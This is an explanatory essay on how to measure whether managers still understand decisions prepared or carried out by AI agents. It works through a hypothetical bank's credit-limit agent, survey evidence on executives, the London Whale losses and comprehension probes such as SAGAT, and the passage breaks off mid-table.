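# Measuring how far human managers still understand the decisions their organisations make

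## What it means for a manager to understand a decision

Organisations use artificial intelligence to prepare, recommend and carry out decisions that their managers once worked out for themselves. An AI-mediated decision is an organisation's decision in which an AI system chose, ranked, summarised or carried out a material part. Managers usually keep the formal duty to approve or stop such decisions and to answer for them afterwards, but they may no longer understand them. Surveys, question tests, prediction tasks, planted mistakes, work records and audits can each give some evidence of whether they do, though the strength of that evidence varies considerably.

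The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating a process can make it harder for people to oversee, partly because their skills decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) applies her argument to AI laboratories, where AI systems now write most of the new code, and calls approval without comprehension "meaningless".

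An imaginary bank lets an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions) set the limits on its customers' credit cards. The agent reviews repayment records, income and spending, raises some limits, lowers others, and writes a short reason in each file. The head of lending approves the policy the agent follows, decides the cases it refers, and answers for the results to the board, the regulator and the customers. In one case, the agent proposes cutting a customer's limit from $8,000 to $3,000 because her income has dropped by a third and she missed a payment in March, and the head of lending approves the cut.

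That approval could reflect several different things. The head of lending clearly has the authority to refuse the change, since one click would keep the old limit. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call this authority causal power and make it one of four conditions for an effective overseer. The others are epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation to notice a risk and pick an action that reduces it), self-control, and intentions that suit the role. A manager can have full causal power and no epistemic access. The model-risk guidance that US banking agencies revised in 2026, where a bank would naturally look for a standard, excludes generative and agentic AI, as Bodkin and colleagues point out.

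The head of lending can also look up the reason in the file. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. A reason that nobody reads meets only the first condition. Reading it may not be enough either, because philosophers disagree about whether one person can give another understanding just by telling them something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) sets out both sides. Myles Burnyeat held that understanding does not pass from speaker to hearer the way knowledge does. Stephen Grimm replies that a one-word answer to "why are you late?" ("traffic") can convey understanding if the listener has the right background. An experienced lender has that background for most limit cuts, so a one-line reason may be enough. But in this case the agent under review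 wrote the reason, so reading it does not give the head of lending an independent view. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a human in the loop is a real safeguard only when able to see into the loop independently.

A manager may also trust an agent because of its results. If card losses have fallen for six quarters, the head of lending has decent grounds for thinking that the agent's limits are sound on the whole. But Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) argue in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that even when an agent makes fewer mistakes than its human reviewers, people still have to decide what they want from the system, weigh its trade-offs and answer for the commitments made in their name. Past losses are also weak evidence about conditions the agent has not yet operated in, such as a recession.

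Comprehension means a person's ability to explain a decision, predict how it would change if the facts changed, and find its errors. This definition leaves out the feeling of having understood, which the philosopher Henk de Regt considers neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

### Elgin's account of understanding

The idea that understanding shows in what people can do with it owes a lot to the philosopher Catherine Elgin. In her summary of *True Enough* (2017), she gives understanding the central place in epistemology that knowledge usually has. Unlike knowledge, which can be of a single isolated fact, understanding is of a topic and comes through a linked set of commitments that stand or fall together. Bloomfield's *Understanding* (2026) applies her account to the engineering of safety-critical systems and identifies five features of it, which carry over to lending fairly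 easily.

Grasping an account means being able to reason and act with it, rather than only recite it. The commitments in the account are also connected, so a surprise about missed payments should unsettle what the head of lending believes about income and losses. Some commitments can be what Elgin calls felicitous falsehoods, simplifications that help because they leave things out. Her example is the ideal gas, a model that is strictly true of no gas but still shows how real gases behave. "The agent cuts limits when debt outgrows income" is a felicitous falsehood if the agent in fact takes in hundreds of other inputs. The account as a whole must also be tied to the facts, since a well-made conspiracy theory is coherent too. Closed files, test results and complaints can connect the account to the facts, provided they really show what the head of lending takes them to show. Finally, the account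 stays open to revision, so the head of lending must change some part of it when a file doesn't fit.

Whether understanding can include falsehoods is contested. *Group Understanding*, a paper in social epistemology, reports that most philosophers who write on the subject hold that understanding requires truth, and it assumes the same. The dispute probably matters less for testing managers than it seems. Zhu and colleagues require a useful simplification to preserve the relationships that matter for its intended use, and an examiner can check whether it does. For example, a head of lending might use a rule of thumb that gives the right answer for salaried customers and the wrong one for the self-employed. The rule is true enough for salaried customers, but an examiner who asked only about them would miss the problem.

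### Five abilities, tried on the credit limit

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) turns Elgin's "grasp" into five abilities: to reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. The paper was written for people who decide whether to deploy advanced AI systems, so applying them to a credit limit decision is an adaptation.

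To reason about the cut, the head of lending would trace how it follows from the file and the bank's policy, and identify which facts mattered most. The fall in income may explain nearly all of the cut, and the missed payment hardly any of it. To explain the cut, the head of lending would put that reasoning in their own words, for instance to a complaints officer who has never seen the file. As a practical test, Barrett and colleagues suggest that the explanation passes if the listener can restate the argument without hearing it again.

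Prediction means working out what the agent would do in cases that did not happen. For example, a manager could predict what limit the agent would have set if the customer's income had held steady and everything else had stayed the same, or whether it would treat a blank income field as zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a comparison with a car mechanic, who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and foresee whether a change in one part will affect the rest.

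Challenging the decision means looking for what might be wrong with it. Suppose the customer is on parental leave and returns to full pay in six weeks. The agent has then mistaken a temporary fall in income for a lasting one, and a head of lending with a working grasp of the policy would at least think to ask which it was. Revising the decision also requires working out what evidence would justify restoring the $8,000, whether the policy should treat temporary falls in income separately, and whether the bank has the data to do so.

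This scheme has little empirical support so far. A team of four tried it for twelve weeks on an imaginary robotics company. They devised tests for the abilities, though they had not yet written a test of revising for one part of the case, and nobody has taken the tests. Writing out what they understood forced team members to admit gaps in a case they had built themselves. That is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that a high score would reflect real understanding. The team suspects that prediction will be an especially important ability to demonstrate.

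### What there is to understand

Barrett and colleagues name four things these abilities can apply to: the justification for calling a system safe, the system in its setting, the decision (its purpose and the consequences if it is wrong), and the choice to frame the decision that way. At the bank, the nearest equivalents are the reasons for this customer's new limit, the agent and policy that produced it, the aim they serve, and the bank's reason for framing the question as it did. "Fewer defaults" and "fewer customers in unmanageable debt" can call for different limits, so the aim is less obvious than it sounds.

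Understanding the rest of a decision is not enough unless the manager also understands how the question was framed. The head of lending may understand the case, the agent and the aim perfectly and still have approved the answer to the wrong question. The bank asked what limit each customer should have, when it could have asked which customers needed a repayment plan. In the robotics trial, the team's question changed from whether to deploy a coding agent to whether to keep paying for the controls that might one day make deployment safe.

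A manager can understand a case without understanding the system behind the decision, which makes testing harder. Zhu and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Emily Sullivan, distinguish understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI system generates its outputs. A lender with twenty years' experience understands credit risk and can give a sensible reason for almost any cut to a credit limit, but it may not be the reason for the agent's output. The lender's explanation would sound excellent, yet the same person might do no better than a novice when asked what the agent would have done with a different income figure.

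### Direct grasp and warranted deference

No head of lending ever understood all of this. Before the agent, statisticians built the scorecards, a credit bureau supplied the scores, and underwriters knew things about their customers that never reached head office. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that because individuals have limited powers of reasoning, institutions must depend on processes that are reliable whether or not each member can justify them.

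Barrett and colleagues therefore allow two ways of holding a part of a decision. With direct grasp, a person can reconstruct, explain and defend the part without help from its authors. With warranted deference, the person cannot do that, but knows what role the part plays and can state grounds for trusting the people who do understand it. Saying "the data team handles that" would not be enough, because it gives no grounds for trust. Deference can also run in a chain, from a chief executive to a technology chief to a research head to the engineers. They leave open what would justify trust at the top of such a chain.

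They also ask the decision-maker to list what he or she does not grasp, and to say for each item whether the decision depends on it. (The list belongs to a longer document, the Personal Understanding Statement.) For the head of lending, part of it might look like this:

| Part of the decision | Grasp | Does the approval depend on it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal computation of the agent's language model | None | No, only its tested behaviour matters | Record the gap and carry on |
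| How the credit bureau compiles its scores | Role only | Yes | Defer to the data team, citing its last accuracy check |
| How the agent treats a temporary fall in income | Partial | Yes | Learn it, defer with stated grounds, or withhold approval |

A score of 60% on questions about the agent would mean little without a baseline, such as how well the same manager or a predecessor could have answered questions about the old scorecard. Otherwise one might blame the AI for ignorance that predates it. Someone also has to write down beforehand what the approval depends on, or people will fail the test for gaps that do no harm. Bodkin and colleagues do this by setting the required depth for each topic. Developers must know the design of their work thoroughly, but need not explain the root causes of a model's behaviour any better than the industry as a whole can.

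### Understanding as a part of oversight

A manager can understand a bad decision and still lack the time to stop it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, keep these matters apart with a small set of terms. They developed the terms for AI research, but nothing in them is peculiar to it. Oversight capacity is the ability to oversee a process, made up of understanding and of the people, time and tools to exercise control. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets:

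oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Capacity does not appear in the formula, because an organisation can have it and not use it. Suppose 400 limit cuts a day need an informed look, the lending department has the staff and knowledge to examine 300, and it actually examines 120. The gap is 280 cases. Hiring or training could close 100 of them, and the other 180 are a matter of the department not doing what it is able to do. If the agent then starts making 800 such cuts a day, the gap grows to 680 without anyone understanding less than before. (Counting cases is crude, since it treats a glance and a proper examination alike.)

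Automation can widen or narrow the gap. According to Chan and colleagues, it may free people's time for review, leave detailed logs and make fewer errors than staff did. It may also produce results that are harder to follow, reduce the number of staff, and remove the hands-on work through which people learned to spot mistakes. Reduced comprehension is therefore only one way the gap can widen, and a comprehension test will not detect the others. Chan and colleagues propose several metrics because no single one tracks all of these effects.

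### What a department understands together

The head of lending works in a team, and a team can understand something that none of its members understands alone. The standard example is the USS Palau, whose crew brought the ship safely to anchor after a serious malfunction. Nobody on the bridge, including the captain and the navigator, could have done this alone. *Group Understanding* uses the case to examine whether a group's understanding is more than the sum of its members' understanding.

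There is no obviously right way to combine individual analysts' understanding into a measure of the department's. Suppose the customer's limit fell because of the drop in income and the missed payment together. One analyst understands only the part about income, a second only the part about the payment, and a third understands both and how they combine. Two of the three understand each reason, so the department passes a test scored reason by reason. It fails a test scored person by person, because only one analyst understands the whole decision.

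Conversely, the members of a group can each understand an event to a degree while the group has no agreed explanation of it. *Group Understanding* describes two hypothetical historians who each correctly identify one sufficient cause of the fall of Rome and reject the other's. Two deputies in a lending department could disagree in the same way about a sudden rise in limit cuts.

Logicians call what the members of a group could come to know by pooling everything each of them knows "distributed knowledge". *Comparing Knowledge* (2025) stresses that this knowledge is only potential. A data scientist and a compliance officer may each hold half of an answer and never speak. Bodkin and colleagues ask that some responsible human understand each key aspect of a piece of work, which ensures that someone holds each part of the answer. Zhu and colleagues also ask that members be able to find and combine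 the relevant expertise, examine their disagreements, and renew the whole capacity when people leave. The stricter standard seems better for a bank, because a customer's complaint or a regulator's question usually involves several specialisms. Even under this standard, the head of lending still needs to understand directly whatever the approval depends on and have good grounds for deferring to others on the rest.

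### Requirements for a measure

A measure of comprehension must be valid, meaning that it detects understanding and not something that resembles it. Zhu and colleagues warn that an assessment may count rehearsed responses as understanding, and fluent talk about lending poses a similar risk. The measure must also be repeatable. This matches Elgin's notion of objectivity, in which any qualified person who carried out the procedure would get the same result, within a margin of error. Two examiners who hear the head of lending explain the same limit cut should give roughly the same mark.

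Comparing managers' understanding over time is harder because standards of understanding shift with the setting. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026) gives the example of a child who tells a simple story about gravity. The story counts as understanding why the Earth goes round the Sun until someone applies the standards of an astrophysics seminar. Similarly, if an examiner becomes stricter or a bank replaces the model inside its agent, a manager's comprehension can appear to fall when the manager has not changed. The record therefore has to include the score, the standard applied and the version of the agent.

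The measure must also be hard to game, because managers will know their jobs may depend on it. Barrett and colleagues build some protection into their sample tests. The examiner withholds the changed cases until the test begins and doesn't reveal how many errors the material contains, and the candidate records each prediction before seeing the outcome. Using new cases in every round makes rehearsal less useful, but it also makes scores harder to compare between rounds unless someone has first checked that the sets of cases are equally difficult.

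## What managers believe they understand, compared with the record

The easiest way to measure how well managers understand decisions is to ask them. The head of lending could rate their own grasp of the credit-limit agent from 1 to 7 in a few seconds, and the bank could repeat the question every quarter. How useful the answers are depends on how accurate managers' beliefs about their own organisations are, which researchers were studying decades before managers began supervising AI agents.

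### How accurately managers saw their firms before AI

In *Opening Pandora's box*, Starbuck and Mezias (1996) looked for research on the accuracy of managers' perceptions and found very little. They searched an index of business journals from 1986 to mid-1992 and found no study that compared managers' perceptions with objective measures. The best evidence came from two 1970s studies by researchers who mainly wanted to check a questionnaire. Tosi, Aldag and Storey asked 102 middle and top managers at 22 firms how uncertain their markets were, then used financial reports and industry statistics to calculate how volatile those markets had been. The correlations ran from −0.29 to +0.07, where +1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation, so managers who called their markets uncertain did not generally work in more volatile ones. Downey, Hellriegel and Slocum put similar questions to 51 division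 heads at one conglomerate and got correlations between −0.24 and +0.21.

Managers may not see the inside of their firms much better. In 1976, Payne and Pugh reviewed scores of studies of how people described their own firm's structure and culture. Apart from the firm's size, the descriptions correlated only weakly with objective measures, and colleagues disagreed so much that an average of their answers had no clear meaning. People of higher status generally took a more favourable view.

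Starbuck and Mezias were not sure whether the errors came from the managers or from the survey questions. They sorted survey questions into three kinds, and the table shows how each kind applies to the bank.

| Kind of question | Example from Starbuck and Mezias | Version for the head of lending | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a fact | How many people does the firm employ? | How many limits did the agent cut last month? | The agent's log |
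| Asks for an interpretation | How often does the firm do formal planning, from "very frequently" to "never"? | Does the agent cut limits often? | The log, once someone has defined "often" |
| Has no factual answer | What percentage has "strategizing" added to the firm's performance? | How much has the agent added to lending profits? | None, unless the bank also ran a comparison without the agent |

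When an industry grows by 10%, a manager used to growth of 3% a year may call it dynamic and one used to 30% may call it static, even if both know the figure. A researcher who marks either answer as wrong is recording an error that the manager didn't make. The objective data can also be wrong. One check of a standard database of company accounts found errors in 30% of its figures for research spending. Researchers also tended to define an industry by its government classification code, but only five of the 70 managers Starbuck and Mezias surveyed could match their competitive environment to such a code. The head of lending's beliefs are easier to check than those managers' were, because the agent logs every limit it changes.

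The pair then gathered their own data. A slide by Starbuck, *My own efforts to study the accuracy of perceptions*, gives the spread of errors among executive MBA students, who were working managers. About 35% were very accurate, with errors below 11%. Another 35% underestimated by 75% to 100%, and 24% overestimated by 200% to 4,800%, which is 3 to 49 times the true figure. An average would hide the split between the accurate third and the others, most of whom were wrong by at least 75%.

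The slide also includes the finding that job experience did not reduce errors. I would be wary of that result if it came from a sample the size of the 1996 one, because Starbuck and Mezias found in simulations that even 1,000 managers would be too few for ordinary regression to estimate such effects accurately.

At a second company, a very large one that the slide does not name, between 40% and 80% of managers answered "I don't know". Without that option on the survey form, many of them would have guessed. *Studying the Accuracy of Managers' Perceptions* (Mezias and Starbuck, 2003) looks back over two decades of this work and concludes that managers' perceptions are often very inaccurate. It recommends training and better technology, but also making organisations robust enough to tolerate misperceptions.

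How much the errors matter is less obvious. Sutcliffe and Weber's *The high cost of accurate knowledge* (2003) found that companies did better financially when their top executives saw their market with moderate accuracy than when the executives were highly accurate or highly inaccurate. A chief executive can perhaps work from a rough picture of the market, but the head of lending has to notice when a particular cut is wrong, and a rough picture may not be enough for that. Maule and Hodgkinson's reply to Mezias and Starbuck, *Re-appraising managers' perceptual errors* (2003), brought in research on calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A manager who knows that their picture is rough can look things up or ask someone, so one who is both wrong and sure is a greater risk to a bank.

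### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a way to reveal misplaced confidence without an outside record. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants first learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

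People rated their understanding of causal mechanisms higher before they tried to explain them than afterwards, an effect that Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. They overestimated their understanding of these mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, of facts such as national capitals, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers have found the illusion in children and in expert adults, so seniority is unlikely to protect a manager from it.

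Part of the explanation may be that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues that people can make this mistake and that everyday English encourages it. Someone who asks of a Bluetooth speaker "how does this work?" usually wants to know which button to press. A head of lending who is asked "how well do you understand the agent?" may likewise think of the dashboard, the approval queue and the override button, and truthfully answer 6 out of 7. A better question would name the mechanism: "How well do you understand what makes the agent cut one customer's limit and leave a similar customer's alone?"

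A version for the bank could run as follows:

1. An examiner lists a dozen things the agent does, such as weighing a missed payment, handling a blank income field and deciding which cases to refer.
2. The head of lending sees sample explanations of different depths and rates their own understanding of all twelve.
3. The examiner draws four at random, and the head of lending explains each step by step, unaided.
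4. The head of lending answers one question on each that depends on the mechanism, and reads an account by the people who test the agent.
5. The head of lending rates the same four again.

Drawing the four at random matters because unusually high scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, an effect called regression to the mean. If the examiner picked the four highest ratings, they would probably drop a little even if the explaining had no effect. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes a dispute over how much of a related finding, that non-experts tend to overrate their skills, comes from regression to the mean alone. A comparison group of managers who rate themselves twice without explaining anything would help separate the effect of explaining from regression to the mean.

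The drop in managers' self-ratings measures overconfidence, not lack of understanding. A manager who gives a rating of 2 before and after isn't overconfident but understands very little. One who stays at 6 may understand the agent very well, or may have written four fluent but mistaken explanations without noticing. Somebody who knows the agent therefore has to mark the explanations. The drop is also a poor measure to track over time, since managers who remember being embarrassed in the spring may rate themselves lower in the autumn.

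AI could make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and that this problem will grow as answers become easier to get. The head of lending can get a reason for any limit cut within seconds, and may come to count those reasons as their own knowledge.

### What executives say about their AI systems

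There are many surveys of executives about AI, but in most of them respondents only give an initial rating of what they can explain and are never asked to explain it.

Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, commissioned one such survey from the Harris Poll. Of 600 chief information officers, 92% said that someone had asked them at least once to defend AI outcomes they couldn't fully explain. The poll ran online between December 2025 and January 2026 and covered organisations with annual revenues above $500 million, IT Brief New Zealand reported. Solutions Magazine's *By 2026, AI will no longer be merely an innovation* reported, apparently from the same poll, that nearly three in ten chief information officers "frequently" face such requests. ABA Journal's *Company execs who don't deliver on AI may face job risks* reported this finding as nearly one-third having faced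 them, without mentioning frequency. Someone who read only that version would conclude that two-thirds had never faced such a request, but Dataiku's figure implies that only 8% had not.

Even the original wording is hard to interpret. Nobody can fully explain the internal computation of a large language model, so a well-informed officer should report the problem, but one who mistakes the agent's one-line reason for a full explanation would not. The question also depends on somebody having asked, so an executive whose board never asks about AI would count among the 8%, however little they understood.

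An earlier Harris Poll for Dataiku, described in Virtualization Review's *Execs Fear Ousting Due to Failed AI Projects* (2025), covered more than 800 senior data executives in eight countries. Four in five said that an accurate AI decision nobody could explain was more dangerous than a wrong one that people could trace, yet only 19% always required AI agents to "show their work" before approval. Gulf News' *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* adds, seemingly from the same poll, that almost 95% could not trace an agent's decisions from end to end for a regulator. The contrast between the executives' view of unexplained decisions and their approval requirements is more informative than either figure alone, although both are self-reported.

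The evidence for smaller firms is weaker but points the same way. In a survey by the website Startups.co.uk, 25% of business leaders struggled to explain AI-generated outputs to stakeholders, while 22% did so "easily". TechRadar's *Is AI really helping your SMB?* (August 2026) reported this as a quarter of executives who "can't explain what their AI actually does", which is a stronger claim. *Business founders don't trust AI, yet half are leaking sensitive data anyway* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes what is probably the same survey, conducted with the accounting-software company Sage among over 400 founders, owners and senior executives of UK startups.

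In Sage's survey of over 2,000 senior finance decision-makers, IT-Online reported, 71% said they would reject an AI tool that was 99% accurate but could not explain its answers. The question was hypothetical, and people who gave that answer may still buy such a tool. Sage also has a commercial interest in the result. *Out of the black box* (2026), by its chief executive, Steve Hare, presents the company's own AI as a "glass box" that shows finance teams how it reaches its numbers. Dataiku has a similar interest. The figures may still be accurate, but sponsors choose the questions, and a finding that executives are comfortable with their AI would not help these companies sell products that explain it.

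Asking different ranks about the same thing gives a partial check. BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026) surveyed 625 chief executives and board members. According to Rework, about 75% of the board members were confident in their understanding of AI, but the chief executives largely disagreed that board members understood it. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer in which 53% of board members, but only 34% of senior executives, said it was consistently clear who makes the decisions about AI. Both results fit Payne and Pugh's observation that people higher up see their organisation more favourably, but they don't show who is right. Chief executives who want their boards to interfere less have a reason to rate the boards' understanding low.

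The accounting and consulting firm EY came closer to checking executives' beliefs against the facts. In June 2025, its *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* compared executives' confidence in their AI systems with the controls their companies had, and found that only a third of companies had responsible controls for their current models. A few months later, EY asked 975 senior executives in 21 countries to pick the appropriate controls for five AI-related risks. EY's *Companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* reports that on average only 12% answered correctly, and that chief risk officers did slightly worse than the rest.

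How badly the executives did depends on how the 12% figure was scored. IT Brief Asia took it to mean that 12% got all five questions right. If so, and if the questions were equally hard and independent of one another, the chance *p* of getting any one of them right would satisfy *p*⁵ = 0.12, which gives *p* ≈ 0.65, or about two correct answers in three. If 12% is instead the average share of correct answers per question, the executives were wrong almost nine times in ten. The questions also concerned controls for AI in general, so the figure cannot show whether any of these executives understood a decision that their own company's AI had made.

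Admissions of ignorance are probably more trustworthy than claims to understand, because they don't make people look good. *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* reports a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, in which 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 20% did not know who would bear ultimate responsibility. Another 32% believed they could halt it within an hour. An organisation can test that belief by timing a practice shutdown.

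Surveys also mix up understanding with related problems. CIO Dive reported that, in an IBM study of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. This finding is about control, and an officer could understand a system perfectly well without fully controlling it.

### Managers who lose first-hand experience

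Some researchers worry more about how managers will learn in future than about what they know now. Dirk Lindebaum of the University of Bath and colleagues at three other universities describe "epistemic deskilling" in an article in the *Academy of Management Review*. They use the term for a gradual loss of the ability to make decisions when people hand too much of their thinking to generative AI. Dunham (2026) interviewed Lindebaum about the article in *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?* The argument is that AI can capture only knowledge that someone has written down or encoded, while managers also depend on tacit knowledge, which comes from dealing with people and problems directly. A manager who asks a chatbot about a conflict in the team instead of talking to the people involved gets an answer but no experience of handling the conflict directly.

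Lindebaum expects this to happen mostly under time pressure. Managers who know they will have to answer for a decision are more likely to think it through, and may even improve, which the article calls epistemic upskilling. Pete Dusché, a leadership consultant whom Dunham also interviewed, points out that time pressure and accountability are separate conditions that can occur together. The head of lending faces a lot of both, and it is not obvious which would have the stronger effect.

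The article by Lindebaum and colleagues is a work of theory, although Dunham calls it a study, and it did not measure any managers' skills before and after they began using AI. Dunham also cites a survey by Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University of 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 tasks they had done with AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical engagement with its output. This is consistent with deskilling, but the workers were describing their own thinking, and a survey taken once cannot show a decline. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader similarly predicts that employees who repeatedly accept a machine's output may lose the expertise to recognise an exception, but he offers this as opinion. A direct test would follow two groups of managers for a year or more, one working with AI and one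 without, and compare their unaided judgement on new cases.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers will default. AI played no part in the loss, but the case is documented well enough to compare what managers believed with the papers circulating at the time. The Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built up positions so large that other traders nicknamed the man who traded them the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations collected the emails and risk reports and published its findings in March 2013 as *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

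JPMorgan limited the office's risk partly through value-at-risk, its estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office's trades pushed the bank over its value-at-risk limit of $125 million for several days. The chief risk officer, John Hogan, and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, emailed their approval of a temporary increase to $140 million. At the end of the month the office switched to a new model, and its reported value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions had not shrunk. Over the first quarter they roughly tripled, from a face value of $51 billion to $157 billion.

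Patrick Hagan, a quantitative analyst in the office, built the new model and presumably understood it best. The bank's Model Review Group approved it, knowing that it ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. After the losses, the bank's own inquiry found an error in one of the formulas. To express a change in rates as a proportion, the spreadsheet should have divided it by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum:

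intended: (new − old) ÷ [(new + old) ÷ 2]

actual: (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

The sum is twice the average, so each change was calculated at half its proper size, which made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. Hagan could have explained the model's design correctly and still been wrong about what the spreadsheet did. Nobody had the understanding that the reviewers and senior managers were relying on.

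The bank had warnings in writing. Emails sent in January included a forecast that the new model would lower the office's value-at-risk by about 44%. Between January and the end of April the office breached its risk limits more than 330 times. In late February, by another risk measure, the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the eventual loss, but a risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". On 13 April Dimon told analysts that the press reports about the trades were a "tempest in a teapot". Four weeks later the bank disclosed losses of about $2 billion, went back to the old model and restated the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

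The emails fit two readings. The managers may have failed to understand the change, or some of the people involved may have understood perfectly well that an office over its limit stood to benefit from a model that produced lower numbers. The documents establish what reached managers and what they approved, but give much less evidence of what they understood. A comprehension probe in the last week of January could have helped to distinguish the two readings by asking each person who approved the change why the risk figure had halved when the positions had not. The head of lending could face a similar question if an update to the agent halved the number of cases it referred while the customers stayed the same.

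## Testing comprehension with questions

A comprehension probe is a short test of what a person understands about a decision. It is given during or soon after the work and, unlike a self-rating, has right and wrong answers. Aviation researchers developed much of the method while studying how well pilots keep track of what is happening around them.

### Freezing the simulation

Researchers call that kind of tracking "situation awareness". The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Her test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), covers all three:

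1. A pilot flies a simulator as usual.
2. At a moment the pilot cannot predict, the experimenter freezes the simulation and blanks the screens.
3. The pilot answers questions from memory, such as where the nearest aircraft is, whether it poses a threat, and where it will be in two minutes.
4. The experimenter restarts the simulation and freezes it again later.
5. Afterwards, the experimenter checks the answers against those of experts who had full knowledge of the situation.

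Blank screens prevent the pilot from looking anything up, and random timing makes it hard to prepare.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, compared 38 ways of measuring situation awareness and found that SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity. Much of that evidence comes from Endsley's analysis of 152 studies in which researchers expected awareness to differ between conditions, for example because one group had more automation. SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5% of them, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used the method as she intended. The true figures could be lower, because Endsley invented SAGAT and studies that found no difference may not have been published. SAGAT scores mostly did not correlate significantly with people's ratings of their own awareness. Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload.

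There is less evidence on reliability. In one study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to a test's questions correlate, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. A low value is not necessarily a flaw here, because a nurse can know a patient's blood pressure but miss a change in breathing.

SAGAT's main rival is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). The experimenter leaves the simulation running and the displays on, puts one question at a time, and records how long the answer takes as well as whether it is right. A pilot who knows where to look can answer quickly without having memorised anything. SPAM detected expected differences in only 64% of studies, however, and its scores vary with workload, partly because people can put off a question until they are less busy. It harmed performance or added to workload in six of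 15 studies that checked, while none of 11 such studies found this for SAGAT. (Other reviews do call SAGAT's freezes intrusive.)

A bank could borrow from both. It can pause the approval queue without building a simulator, because credit limits don't change while an examiner is asking questions. But a pilot has to remember the current situation, while the head of lending can normally reopen a file, so a test done entirely from memory would penalise managers for forgetting details they could find in five seconds. It seems better to let them see the customer's records for most questions and hide only the reason the agent wrote.

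### Operators who had been out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, an older kind of AI that applies stored rules, and studied what operators did when it failed. Lower situation awareness went together with slower decisions after the failure. They thought awareness most likely fell because operators had shifted from actively working things out to passively taking in the system's output. The amount of control operators kept made a large difference.

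This finding matters for probes because it connects a score to how quickly people can take over, which organisations care about. It also suggests a remedy, which is to keep people involved in the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels of automation, which researchers had proposed for this purpose. The bank could have its lenders set the limit themselves in one case out of ten, and see whether their scores on the other nine improved.

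### Developers learning with an AI assistant

Programmers have taken part in more of the recent experiments than any other profession. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people, most of them freelance or professional software developers, who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They randomly assigned half to do two coding tasks with a chat assistant and half to do them without one. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and could write complete, correct code for both tasks. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and was told to finish as fast as possible. They then took a quiz without help.

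The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points. In some, people had to diagnose faulty code. Others tested whether they could follow what code did, or covered the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that involved writing code, because small syntax errors, which anyone can fix with a quick search, would have lowered scores.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (*p* = 0.010). A summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. But 4.15 points out of 27 is 15.4%, so the average without AI was probably closer to the 65% shown in the summary's chart. The AI group was not significantly faster, but everyone in it finished, while four of the 26 people working without AI ran out of time on the second task.

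The gap was widest on the questions about faulty code, which test the skill an overseer needs most. People without the assistant ran into more errors while working and had to fix them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. This group also reported learning more, so participants had at least some sense of the difference.

Scores varied far more within the AI group than between the two groups. After watching the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of its members by how they had used the assistant:

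| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
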